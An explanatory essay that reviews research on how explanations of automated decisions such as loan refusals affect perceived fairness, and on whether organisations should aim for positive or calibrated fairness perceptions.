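# Explanations and perceived fairness: whether to aim for positive or calibrated perceptions

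## Explanations, fairness and perceived fairness

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions about people. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort job applications. Most learn from records of past cases, and the resulting models are often too complex for anyone to read. Explanations are the usual remedy. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions. Explanations also change how people feel about a decision. *Perceived fairness* is a person's own judgment of how fair a decision, procedure or system is, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.

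Suppose a man applies to a finance company that lends online for property. He asks to borrow $71,000 over 480 months for a property in a city. He earns $3,069 a month, has a degree and a good credit history, is single with no dependents, and has no co-applicant. The company's system turns him down, and the company sends him an explanation. It lists the eleven facts used in the decision in order of importance, with credit history first and gender last. It also gives three changes, any one of which would have got him the loan: a co-applicant earning at least $800 a month, a term of 408 months or less, or a property in a rural area.

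Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, wrote this case for an experiment. The applicant is a record from a public dataset of home-loan decisions, and the refusal comes from a model they trained on other records in the dataset. In their pilot, 58 people read about such refusals with varying amounts of explanation. Those who saw only the list of facts rated the procedure's fairness 3.28 out of 5 on average. Those who also saw the ranking rated it 3.40, and those who saw the ranking and the three changes rated it 3.91. Trust in the system rose too, from 2.92 to 3.83. The sample was very small, and the effect on procedural fairness weakened to marginal significance once the researchers controlled for participants' gender. But the model was the same in every group, and every applicant was refused.

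Suppose the applicant reacts as those readers did and feels fairly treated. If the system is fair, he now believes something true that he could not have seen for himself. If it favours one sex over the other, the explanation has made him less likely to complain about a system he ought to object to. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which participants rated one patently unfair model as fairer when they also received information that had no bearing on its fairness. Because of this risk, Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, proposed that explanations should aim for calibrated perceptions, which are high when a system is fair and low when it is unfair.

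### Decision subjects and decision-makers

The applicant is a *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. If a loan officer at the company read the system's recommendation and then made up her own mind, she would be the *decision-maker*, and she would need an explanation for a different purpose. Schoeffer and Kuehl point out that decision-makers mostly want to make good decisions by some set target, so an explanation works for them if it makes their decisions more accurate. The applicant has no such target. He wants to know why the system refused him and whether it treats him fairly. Schoeffer and Kuehl do not think he should be responsible for vetting the system. They argue only that judging its fairness correctly would still help him if regulators or the company's own staff audit it badly or selectively.

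People in the two roles can mean different things by fairness. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) reports discussions with participants from Kiva, a platform where individuals choose which borrowers to fund. A recurring theme was autonomy, specifically how far Kiva should decide the order in which loans appear and how far lenders should filter and sort for themselves. This is a decision-maker's concern, and a refused borrower would be unlikely to raise it first.

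Most experiments on decision subjects use other people as stand-ins for them. The 58 people in the pilot read about somebody else's refusal and lost nothing by it, so their ratings are at best a guide to how the applicant would feel.

### Two formal criteria

*Formal fairness* means meeting a stated criterion that one can check against a system's decisions or inputs. Two criteria matter most for the lender, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out both. Let A be an applicant's group (say, 0 for men and 1 for women), and let Ŷ = 1 mean that the system approves the loan.

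*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates across the groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

*Equality of opportunity* requires equal approval rates among the qualified. Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would in fact repay. Then:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

A lender can satisfy equality of opportunity without satisfying demographic parity. In a made-up example, 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. The lender approves 45 men and 30 women, all of whom would repay. Approval rates are 45% and 30%, so demographic parity fails. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 45 of 60 men and 30 of 40 women, or 75% of each group, so equality of opportunity holds. A looser version of demographic parity requires only that neither group's approval rate fall below a fixed share of the other's. *Fair Supervised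 Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) gives the example of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, which sets the share at 0.8. The lender fails that test too, since 30 divided by 45 is about 0.67.

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when the system has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, while equality of opportunity always allows one.

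Its own practical weakness is that one has to know who was qualified, and *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that labels for correct outcomes are difficult or even impossible to collect. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The dataset behind the example lacks even the repayment records of successful applicants, since it records only which applications succeeded. The difficulty of getting these labels is one reason experiments rely on demographic parity. Schoeffer and Kuehl chose it for their first design because it is prominent in the literature and easy to implement. They planned a fair system trained with a parity constraint and an unfair one whose decisions depend wholly or mostly on gender.

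Both criteria compare rates across many applicants, so neither applies to a single refusal, and the man with the $71,000 application sees only one decision. He might be reassured that gender comes last in the ranking, or wish that the lender had left it out altogether. But Hardt and colleagues explain that removing the protected attribute does not work as a safeguard, because other features can carry the same information. In the lender's data, income, co-applicant income and marital status could together indicate reasonably well who is a woman.

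### Perceived fairness and its four dimensions

A system that passes a formal fairness test may still strike people as unfair. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, give two reasons: people may hold a different idea of fairness from the one in the test, or they may lack the means to assess the system. The first reason applied to some participants in *I think this is fair* (2025), who assessed a credit model. Twenty-six looked at its outcomes, but four thought that fairness meant deciding by each person's ability to afford the loan. Three of the 26 also wanted to leave out features such as gender and telephone as irrelevant, a safeguard that Hardt and colleagues reject.

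Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, develop the second reason. They suppose that people judge a system against their own mental model of what it contains and how it works. People with the time and motivation may build that model by weighing the information carefully, while others rely on surface cues and rules of thumb. If so, an applicant's judgment may rest on a mistaken idea of the system. The project is at an early theoretical stage and has not yet tested this hypothesis.

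Researchers have drawn on work in organisational justice, the study of how employees judge their employers' treatment of them, to measure perceived fairness. That literature divides fairness into four dimensions. *Adding the "In" to Justice* (Colquitt, Long and colleagues, 2015) ties each dimension to the rules that people expect others to keep. The sample items below come from studies of automated decisions.

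| Dimension | Rules | Sample item | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | The outcome is equitable | "The individual deserved this outcome given their circumstances or behaviour" | Binns and colleagues |
| Procedural | The process is consistent, accurate and unbiased, and people have a voice in it | "Those procedures are free of bias" | Schoeffer and colleagues |
| Interpersonal | Treatment is respectful and proper | "Are the applicants treated with respect?" | Schoeffer and Kuehl |
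| Informational | Explanations are truthful and give a justification | "The automated decision system explains decision-making procedures thoroughly" | Schoeffer and colleagues |

Lindermayr and colleagues observe that demographic parity is closest to the distributive dimension of fairness, since both concern who gets what. Formal metrics are much less useful for assessing respectful treatment, adequate explanation or the right to contest a decision.

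The dimensions correlate strongly in workplace research and together predict people's overall judgment of fairness, but they are distinct. In the loan pilot, Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who understood the explanation better also rated informational fairness higher (a correlation of 0.69), while the correlation between understanding and procedural fairness was weak and not statistically significant (0.23). An applicant can feel well informed about a procedure he thinks is unfair, so a study that reports only a rise in informational fairness has not shown that anyone finds the decision fairer.

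The questionnaires also have problems. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested items written to assess human decision-makers and found that people struggled with some of them, particularly those about personal treatment, such as whether they had been able to express their feelings. The researchers dropped these items, although several interviewees later complained that automated decisions were impersonal. Participants also tended to treat every item as an indirect way of asking whether they agreed with the decision, so the researchers put a separate question about agreement first.

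*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, none of which used a validated scale for automated decisions. Seven relied on a single question such as "how fair was the decision?", and 16 adapted scales made for human decisions. Researchers still use single ratings. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated an algorithm's fairness once, from 0 to 6. Researchers cannot tell from such a score whether participants were responding to the outcome, the procedure or the explanation.

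In the standard workplace questionnaire, employees rate how far their organisation kept the rules of justice, from "to a very small extent" upwards, but not whether anyone broke them. Colquitt and colleagues found that a measure covering both explained more of the variation in how employees reacted. Because the standard questionnaire hardly registers injustice, it is a poor way for the lender to find out whether people notice an unfair system.

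### Five kinds of explanation

Binns and colleagues drew four kinds of explanation from technical and legal writing: input influence, sensitivity, case-based and demographic. Certification-based explanations, which report the result of an audit, were added later. The table gives a version of each for the refused applicant. The sensitivity text follows the original experiment, but the other texts and their figures are fictitious.

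| Kind | What the lender would tell the applicant | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Your credit history counted in your favour (++). The length of the loan (−−) and your income (−) counted against you. Your gender made no difference. | The single case, in this form |
| Sensitivity | We would have approved the loan if the term had been 408 months or less. | The single case |
| Case-based | An earlier applicant much like you earned $3,150 a month and asked for $70,000 over 480 months. We refused that loan too. | The single case, by comparison with another |
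| Demographic | We approve 64% of single applicants, 71% of graduates and 66% of applicants with property in a city. | The system |
| Certification-based | Independent experts tested our system for bias against different groups and found that it meets the required standard. | The system |

Input influence can explain either one decision or the whole system, depending on how it is calculated. Binns and colleagues present it as an account of one decision, with plus and minus signs showing the strength and direction of each factor. Schoeffer and Kuehl plan to compute it for the whole system by permutation importance, which measures how much worse the model's predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled among all the applicants. The applicant's ranking is of this second type, and it puts credit history first. His own credit history is good, so it is unlikely to be why he was refused.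 He will misunderstand the ranking if he reads it as a list of reasons for his own refusal.

Sensitivity explanations are the most useful to someone who wants to apply again. They could in principle also expose discrimination directly, by telling an applicant that the system would have approved the loan had he been a woman, but only if the lender chooses to report that change. Schoeffer and colleagues drew their changes from features that 20 surveyed researchers had identified as ones people could act on. Gender was not among the top five, so no applicant in the experiment could have learned from the three reported changes that it mattered.

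In Schoeffer and Kuehl's design, a case-based explanation compares the applicant's record with the closest one in the training data. Which record is closest depends on the data and not on the model, so a fair and an unfair system trained on the same records would give the applicant the same explanation.

Demographic explanations come closest to demographic parity because they consist of approval rates. But to check parity, the applicant needs to compare the rates for men and women. In the car-insurance example that Binns and colleagues showed participants, 29% of female drivers had qualified for the cheapest tier, but the example included no figure for male drivers. Such rates also don't help anyone understand a particular refusal. One interviewee complained that a statistic like this offered "no information you can do anything with".

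A certificate doesn't help there either, but it does directly address whether the system is fair. The applicant has to take it on trust because he cannot repeat the audit. Unless the lender names the criterion, he also cannot tell whether the experts tested for the kind of fairness he cares about.

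## Why organisations want decisions to be perceived as fair

The lender would like the man it refused to feel fairly treated. If he does, he may apply again with a shorter term instead of complaining to a regulator. Public authorities have the same interest on a larger scale, because they cannot watch or punish everyone who might ignore a decision. The case for explaining decisions so that people find them fair has three premises:

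1. Explaining a decision makes people judge it fairer.
2. People who feel fairly treated accept decisions and comply with them.
3. Acceptance and compliance are good.

If all three are true, organisations should explain their decisions in ways that raise perceived fairness. The case is strongest when an automated system is better than the officials it replaces. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, point out that citizens may refuse to cooperate with a procedure that seems unfair, even if its decisions are more accurate and equitable. Officials who expect that reaction may never introduce the procedure. An explanation that persuaded citizens the procedure was fair would then make better decisions possible with little downside.

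Another argument for giving reasons rests on respect and does not depend on what people do afterwards. Giving someone reasons treats them as a person who can understand a decision and respond to it. Tyler and Meares (2014) describe the psychological side, which is that people take the way legal authorities treat them as a sign of what those authorities think of them and their group. The moral claim is that the lender owes the applicant its reasons even if hearing them does not improve his opinion of the lender.

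### Whether explanations raise perceived fairness

Henning and Langenbach ran the largest experiment on this question. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official letters. In one, an authority refused to move an asylum seeker to a reception centre near his sister. In the others, a mother failed to get a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student a place in a master's programme. Each participant saw one of five versions of the letters, ranging from no reasons to a full account of the case. Some letters carried an official's signature, while others stated that a machine had decided without human involvement. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant.

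The table shows what each version added to the daycare refusal. Each gain is relative to a letter that gave no reasons, averaged over all three letters.

| Kind of reason | What the daycare letter added | Gain, human decider | Gain, automated decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebic | We allocate places under the applicable regulations. | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | Allocation depends on the capacity of the centres you chose. | 0.34 | 0.48 |
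| Sensitivity | The rule, plus: we could have offered you a place if you had considered centres further away. | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Causal | The rule, plus: the centres you named have no free places. | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons specific to the applicant's case raised the ratings roughly two to four times as much as general reasons did. They also raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones. Participants rated human decisions higher than automated ones by about half a point or more when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, but by about 0.2 points when the reasons were specific to the case. The ratings of the decision and of the treatment rose together. For automated letters, both were just under 2.7 without reasons and above 3.7 with case-specific reasons. Both were still below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the reasons made these refusals seem less unfair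 but did not persuade the average reader that they were fair.

The placebic letter raised the ratings even though it told readers nothing, since every German authority has to follow the applicable regulations. This is a problem for the view that people respond to information. In the university case, when a human had decided, the placebic letter was rated higher than the letter with the abstract rule. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the rule in that letter was too long, but they could not confirm this with their design. They also did not compare a fair authority with an unfair one, so their results show that reasons raise ratings, but not whether readers would have noticed if the authority had been discriminating against people.

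Schoeffer and colleagues followed up their loan pilot with a larger experiment, *There Is Not Enough Information*, in which 397 people each read about two refused applications. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan, and the other three saw the same amounts of explanation as in the pilot. Average ratings of informational fairness rose with each increase in explanation, from 2.71 to 2.93, 3.30 and 3.68 out of 5. Ratings of trustworthiness rose from 3.01 to 3.51.

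The researchers state that ratings of informational fairness do not assess whether the system's procedures or outcomes are fair. In their model, the extra information raised trust by making people feel better informed, but its remaining direct effect on trust was slightly negative. The fullest explanation prompted one participant to object that it was unfair to consider gender at all and to ask how much it had counted.

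People comparing humans with machines can also feel better informed by one and more fairly treated by the other. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, gave 196 people identical explanations of refused loans and told half of them that a human had decided. Those who believed a system had decided rated informational fairness higher (3.68 against 3.47), while trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly. Henning and Langenbach found that people preferred human deciders, but they had asked about the decision and the treatment.

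Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) found in *Explanations that backfire* that explanations did not affect perceived fairness. They divided 573 people into eight groups. Each group judged a system that either set priorities for medical treatment or predicted reoffending, and saw no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding, and simple explanations had stronger effects on both than detailed ones. Fairness ratings were lower for the reoffending system than for the medical one. The experiment had about 70 people in each group, compared with more than 400 in Henning and Langenbach's, so it could have missed a modest effect. Participants may also have made up their minds about whether a machine should predict reoffending before they read any explanation.

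These experiments support the premise best for informational fairness, which is the least surprising result, since people are mostly reporting that they received an explanation. Distributive fairness rose in the German experiment. The evidence on procedural fairness is weaker. The rise in the loan pilot was statistically weak, and the question that Henning and Langenbach call procedural asked how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. That is at least as close to interpersonal fairness, which none of these experiments measured separately.

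### Whether people who feel fairly treated accept and comply

The idea that perceived fairness produces compliance comes mainly from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who argued in 1990 that people's willingness to obey the law depends largely on how fairly they think the authorities enforce it. He tested this by surveying the same Chicago residents more than once. MacCoun's review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), reports that people's earlier views of the police and courts predicted their later compliance significantly better than their earlier compliance predicted their later views. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because law-abiding people think well of the police.

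Tyler's later work with Yuen Huo had more mixed results. They surveyed Californians about their encounters with legal authorities and measured how strongly judgments about fairness were associated with accepting the authority's decision. The standardised coefficient was 0.32 for fair treatment and 0.09 for a fair outcome, where 0 means no association. But when they measured compliance directly, the coefficient for fair treatment was only 0.06. Tyler and Huo attribute this to fear of punishment, which can make people comply whatever they think of the authority. MacCoun adds that some studies confusingly use "compliance" to mean only an attitude of acceptance.

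Perceived fairness is also linked to whether dismissed workers sue. MacCoun describes a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. How their employers had treated them during the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they sued than how much money they could expect to win. Follow-up interviews four months later suggested that the treatment influenced the decision to sue more than the decision influenced how workers remembered the treatment. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure that workers found their treatment honest and respectful.

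All of this evidence is correlational, so it cannot establish that feeling fairly treated changes what people do. A field study by Greenberg (1990), *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, comes closer. A manufacturer in the American Midwest had lost two large contracts and was about to cut pay by 15% for ten weeks in two of its plants. Greenberg helped the company announce the cut differently at each plant.

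In Plant A, the company president held a meeting of about 90 minutes. The president showed charts of the firm's finances, promised that everyone would take the same pay cut and that nobody would lose their job, repeatedly expressed regret, and spent about an hour answering questions. In Plant B, a vice president held a meeting of about 15 minutes, told staff that the company had lost its contracts and that the cut would last ten weeks, and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Staff at a third plant, which was unaffected by the lost contracts, kept their normal pay.

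Greenberg measured theft as the percentage of stock not accounted for by sales, waste or ordinary use. During the pay cut, the rate was 8.9% in Plant B, 5.7% in Plant A and 3.7% in the plant with normal pay. Twelve workers in Plant B resigned, compared with one in Plant A. Staff in Plant B also rated their pay as much less fair than before, while ratings in Plant A hardly changed. When normal pay returned, the differences in theft disappeared.

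The study is impressive because it measured behaviour, but it had only one plant for each condition. Greenberg chose at random which of the two would get the fuller explanation, which doesn't rule out relevant differences that already existed between the plants. Besides the fuller explanation, Plant A's meeting had a more senior speaker, more time and much more remorse, and Greenberg acknowledges that he could not separate these influences. He also could not trace thefts to individuals, so he could not check whether the people who felt most unfairly paid were the ones stealing.

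Another study of theft offers less support for explanations in particular. *Correlates of Employee Theft* reports a survey of employees at 18 fast-food restaurants. Their views of procedural justice helped account for how much theft they had observed, but their views of interactional justice, which covers both respectful treatment and adequate explanation, did not.

So the second premise holds fairly well for acceptance and less well for compliance. In Greenberg's study, the company really had lost its contracts, and the president announced a temporary cut that everyone would share. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about what happens when an organisation explains a decision it could not honestly defend.

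### Whether acceptance is good

An applicant who accepts a lender's refusal saves himself a pointless appeal if the system is fair. If it is unfair, he has less reason to contest a decision that he ought to contest. Compliance is hardly relevant here, since a refused applicant has nothing to obey. The lender benefits from being thought fair mainly because the applicant does not complain. This may also harm others, because complaints are one way for regulators to find out that a system discriminates.

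The estimate of $13,200 per dismissal is a saving for employers. Some of it would come from avoiding lawsuits by workers who had no case and were only angry about how their employer had dismissed them, and everyone is better off without those lawsuits. But some of it could come from workers who had a good case and never brought it.

Greenberg wrote that explanations work only if people see them as "honest, genuine, and not manipulative". A skilled manipulator could meet this condition, since it concerns only how an explanation comes across. In other work from the same year, he distinguished looking fair from being fair and discussed how organisations manage impressions of justice. An organisation that wants only acceptance has a reason to look fair, but being fair is only one way to do that and often not the easiest.

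MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword for much the same reason. People's wish to be heard and treated with dignity helps a diverse society settle its conflicts, but it also leaves them open to exploitation by whoever controls the procedure. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which an experimenter set students a demanding work target. Some students had no say. Others gave their opinion before the decision was final, and the experimenter then eased the target. A third group gave their opinion only after hearing that the decision was final, and the experimenter listened and then repeated the decision. This last group rated the procedure as less fair than those who had spoken in time did, but as fairer than those who had no say did. They also felt that they had more control than the students who had no say, although the experimenter had told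 them that they had none.

MacCoun also describes a real settlement conference that a colleague attended. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that she would reject them because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and let her tell her story. She then agreed to the settlement. The settlement may have been good, and she may have been glad to speak, but the hearing was for show and would have worked just as well if the settlement had been bad.

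Human review of automated decisions can have a similar effect. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated a human's decisions as fairer than an algorithm's, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. Among Black liberals, the gap only partly closed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight may make a substantively flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

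One reply to this worry is that people who can see for themselves that a result is wrong will not think it fair just because the procedure looks fair. MacCoun cites an experiment in which participants who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent judged his conviction unfair, however fair the trial had been. This is reassuring where people have such evidence, but the refused applicant knows only his own case, so he has to rely on the sort of cues that an organisation can easily supply.

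The other reply is that acceptance can be good for the person who accepts. Psychologists who study coping regard adjusting to circumstances as a normal part of mental health, and MacCoun takes this seriously. If the applicant cannot overturn the refusal, believing that it was fair may spare him some bitterness. But this is a poor reason for the lender to encourage the belief when he could appeal, because the lender would be helping him put up with a situation it could change.

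Tyler has written that his model leaves open whether people ought to defer to legal authorities. MacCoun thinks researchers can make progress on this question without imposing their own standard of justice, by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. He also wants more research on the authorities, and on why they choose procedures that are only symbolic. Both suggestions, like the argument for calibrated perceptions, start from the possibility that people who rate a procedure as very fair are mistaken.

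### What survives when the system is unfair

An unfair lender can use the first two premises as easily as a fair one. None of the evidence for them requires the decision-maker to be fair, and in most of the experiments nobody checked whether it was. The third premise fails when the lender is unfair, because explanations then lead people to accept something they have good reason to resist.

Part of the practical case still holds, because some reactions to unfairness are harmful even when the grievance is justified. MacCoun cites a re-analysis of an experiment on domestic violence in Milwaukee, which found that how unfairly suspects thought the police had behaved predicted later violence better than whether the police had arrested them. Treating suspects better would be worthwhile if it prevented some of that violence, whether or not the arrests were justified. But good treatment also seems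 to discourage lawsuits, which are one way people get unfair decisions corrected. To prevent the harm without suppressing complaints, an organisation has to tell people how to appeal as well as the reasons for its decision.

The argument from respect holds up better because it never relied on acceptance. It requires the reasons people are given to be true. If the lender turned an applicant down because of her sex but told her that the problem was the length of the loan, she would have no real reason to respond to, however polite the letter. The argument therefore differs from a claim that Henning and Langenbach mention, that there is value in using procedures which the public perceives as fair. An unfair authority could create that perception through skilful communication.

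Henning and Langenbach note that a truthful account of what would have changed a decision may include an unlawful criterion. For example, a lender whose system counted sex against women would have to admit this to the women it refused. They would rate the decision as very unfair and have what they needed to challenge it.

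## How a favourable outcome raises perceived fairness

Henning and Langenbach's experiment used only refusal letters, and Schoeffer and colleagues showed their participants only loan refusals. This let the researchers isolate the effect of the explanation. But real lenders approve some applicants, and people tend to think a system is fairer when it has decided in their favour.

*Outcome favourability* is whether a person gets the result they wanted, whether or not that result is fair. Suppose a lender approves a man who is unlikely to repay. The outcome is favourable to him but unfair to people with similar records whom the lender refused. If the lender had refused him too, he would have been disappointed but would have had no grounds for calling the decision unfair. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cite a review by Skitka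 and colleagues which found that favourability and outcome fairness are distinguishable in the data as well as in theory. In that review, favourability accounted for 24% of the variation in people's satisfaction with a task and 7% of the variation in their commitment to an organisation.

### Judging somebody else's outcome

In an experiment published in 2022, three of the researchers from Shulner-Tal, Kuflik and colleagues (2024), *Who Made That Decision and Why?*, studied perceptions of a fictitious hiring system. The system took in a candidate's CV, university, class rank, experience, personality test, references and interview notes, and produced a recommendation on a five-step scale. The candidate was average, ranking 48th in a class of 103. Co-workers had liked the candidate, and the interviewer wrote that the company "may consider" going ahead, so either a positive or a negative recommendation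 was defensible. The researchers varied which of the two the system gave and which of the five kinds of explanation came with it.

Perceived fairness depended mainly on the recommendation. Explanations raised perceived fairness when the recommendation was positive but had a negligible effect when it was negative. They affected how well people understood the result in both cases. The wording of the explanations may be partly responsible for this difference. The input-influence explanation gave the candidate nine plus signs and three minus signs, which explains a recommendation to hire but would be puzzling after a rejection.

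All the participants judged the same system, with no unfair version for comparison. The experiment therefore shows how strongly the outcome influences people's judgments, but it cannot test calibration. For example, the certification explanation stated that experts had found the system fair, but no participant saw that statement about an unfair system.

The 2024 experiment also varied the candidate, who was either above or below average. Each of 3,068 participants read one of 72 scenarios, in which an AI system or a human expert assessed the candidate and made a positive, neutral or negative recommendation, with one of the five explanations or none. Participants rated fairness from −3 to 3, with no zero, so they could not give a neutral rating. The table shows how strongly each factor was associated with their ratings. The coefficients come from an ordinal regression, so they are not points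 on the rating scale.

| Comparison | AI decider | Human decider |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rather than negative recommendation | 0.369 | 0.326 |
| Neutral rather than negative recommendation | 0.341 | 0.310 |
| Above-average rather than below-average candidate | 0.285 | 0.235 |
| Sensitivity explanation rather than none | 0.456 | not significant |
| Certification explanation rather than none | 0.451 | not significant |

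For the AI system, the two best explanations had somewhat larger coefficients than a positive recommendation. This does not overturn the 2022 result, because Shulner-Tal and colleagues left whether explanations have different effects after positive and negative recommendations for future work.

Average ratings for each combination of candidate and recommendation were high when the recommendation suited the candidate and low when it did not, including when a below-average candidate got a positive recommendation. Participants apparently objected to undeserved favours as well as undeserved rejections, so they were judging more than favourability. But if they had cared only about the match, the high ratings for positive recommendations of strong candidates would have been roughly offset by the low ratings for positive recommendations of weak ones, and the overall coefficient would have been close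 to zero. Neutral recommendations were rated almost as highly as positive ones, so participants seem to have disliked rejections in particular. Self-interest cannot explain this, because none of the participants was the candidate.

A related effect appears in *Artificial fairness?*, where participants considered successful police decisions less biased than unsuccessful ones, whether or not an algorithm had been involved. They seem to have treated a good result as a sign that the officer was impartial, although it does not show this.

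Shulner-Tal and colleagues offer their findings as a guide to using explanations to improve people's perceptions of AI decisions. They add that someone still has to examine whether the system is actually fair, because they do not want to mislead users into thinking an unfair system is fair.

### Judging one's own outcome

The effect is easier to measure when people think the decision is about them. Wang and colleagues told 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, about a new algorithm for awarding the "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Some workers saw that the algorithm's error rate was between 6% and 7% for every gender and racial group. Others saw rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and of 0.7% for white people and up to 14.1% for other racial groups. The workers then submitted their ID and were told that they had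 passed or failed. The researchers had assigned these results at random, and told the workers so at the end.

Failing lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, while seeing the biased error rates lowered it by 0.41. The effects were almost the same, at 1.03 and 0.40, in a regression that included both. The table shows the ratings that regression predicts for a worker who had thought they would pass.

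| | Similar error rates | Biased error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Worker passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Worker failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

A biased algorithm that passed the worker therefore gets a rating 0.64 points higher than an unbiased one that failed them. But the outcome barely changed the ratings given by the 70 workers with more than a bachelor's degree.

The comparison between 1.03 and 0.40 depends on how the researchers described bias. They tested only one set of biased error rates, and an error rate does not show whether the mistakes help or harm a group. A woman who saw the 10.7% figure could have thought the algorithm was passing too many women. A plainer description of discrimination might have lowered the ratings further.

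Even so, an effect of this size would make average ratings a poor way to compare lenders. If it also held for loans, a lender that approved 90% of its applicants would be rated about 0.41 points higher than one that approved 50%, a difference as large as the drop in ratings from the biased error rates. Anyone measuring calibration therefore has to control for the outcome.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied decisions with real but smaller stakes. At a German university, 329 students in 39 courses stated which presentation or project topics they preferred, and the same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course. Some lecturers said an AI had allocated the topics. Others claimed to have done it themselves, and took a two- or three-minute break to make this believable. In about half the courses, students also heard that the process was fair.

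Neither announcement affected how fair the students thought the process was. The Bayes factor for the effect of calling the process fair was 0.19, which means the data fitted a model without that effect about five times better than a model with it. Students who considered their own topic more favourable gave higher ratings on all four dimensions of fairness. The evidence was strongest for distributive fairness, as one would expect, but it was also overwhelming for how respectfully they had been treated and how well the process had been explained.

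These students rated the favourability of their topics in the same survey, after the allocation, so the direction of the link is uncertain. A student who felt badly treated may have rated the topic lower as a result. *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, avoids this problem with an experiment that gave 929 people favourable or unfavourable outcomes in four scenarios. It found that the outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust in the AI and willingness to accept its decisions.

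### Fair procedures and bad outcomes

These results seem to leave little room for procedure, whereas earlier research on organisations found that people who consider a procedure fair also judge its outcome more kindly, even when the outcome is bad for them. That research also found that the procedure matters most to people who lose. Choi and Chao's explanation, in *For Me or Against Me?* (2024), is that people who get what they wanted have no reason to ask how the decision was made, while people who don't will examine who made it and whether the decision-maker was impartial.

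Their own six experiments, with 2,794 participants, fit this account. In one, students imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and a job offer. Losing the dispute lowered the perceived fairness of a human manager by 1.84 points on a 7-point scale, and that of an AI system by 0.89. In a similar experiment about a bonus, with 421 American adults, the drops were 2.35 for the human and 1.51 for the AI. People who won rated the human and the AI similarly. Choi and Chao found that people thought the AI fairer partly because they saw it as unemotional. Reminding participants that AI can be biased reduced its advantage.

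So the choice of decision-maker mattered only to the people who lost, and it mattered less to them than losing did. The choice may not matter in every setting. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which nearly 250 people applied for a role online and were either accepted or rejected. Their perceptions of fairness did not seem to depend on whether they heard that an algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm had made the decision.

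Calling the process fair did not help even the students who disliked their topics, but this does not contradict the earlier finding, which is about people who believe that a procedure was fair. The lecturers' announcement did not raise the students' ratings of procedural fairness, so the result cannot show what effect seeing the procedure as fairer would have had. Esch and colleagues also recommend testing outcomes worse than an unwelcome topic.

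Much the same applies to openness about how a system works. Wang and colleagues told some workers that the organisation published the features its algorithm used, along with benchmarks of its accuracy. This did not soften the effect of failing, and it increased the damage from biased error rates by about half a point, perhaps because people expect more of an organisation that presents itself as open. But these workers only heard that the information existed, so they had no new facts to help them judge their own result. In their 2025 experiment, Esch and colleagues varied how much information people received about the AI's decision process. They had predicted that a moderate amount would work best and that transparency would matter more after a bad outcome, but they found evidence against any overall effect of transparency on people's perceptions.

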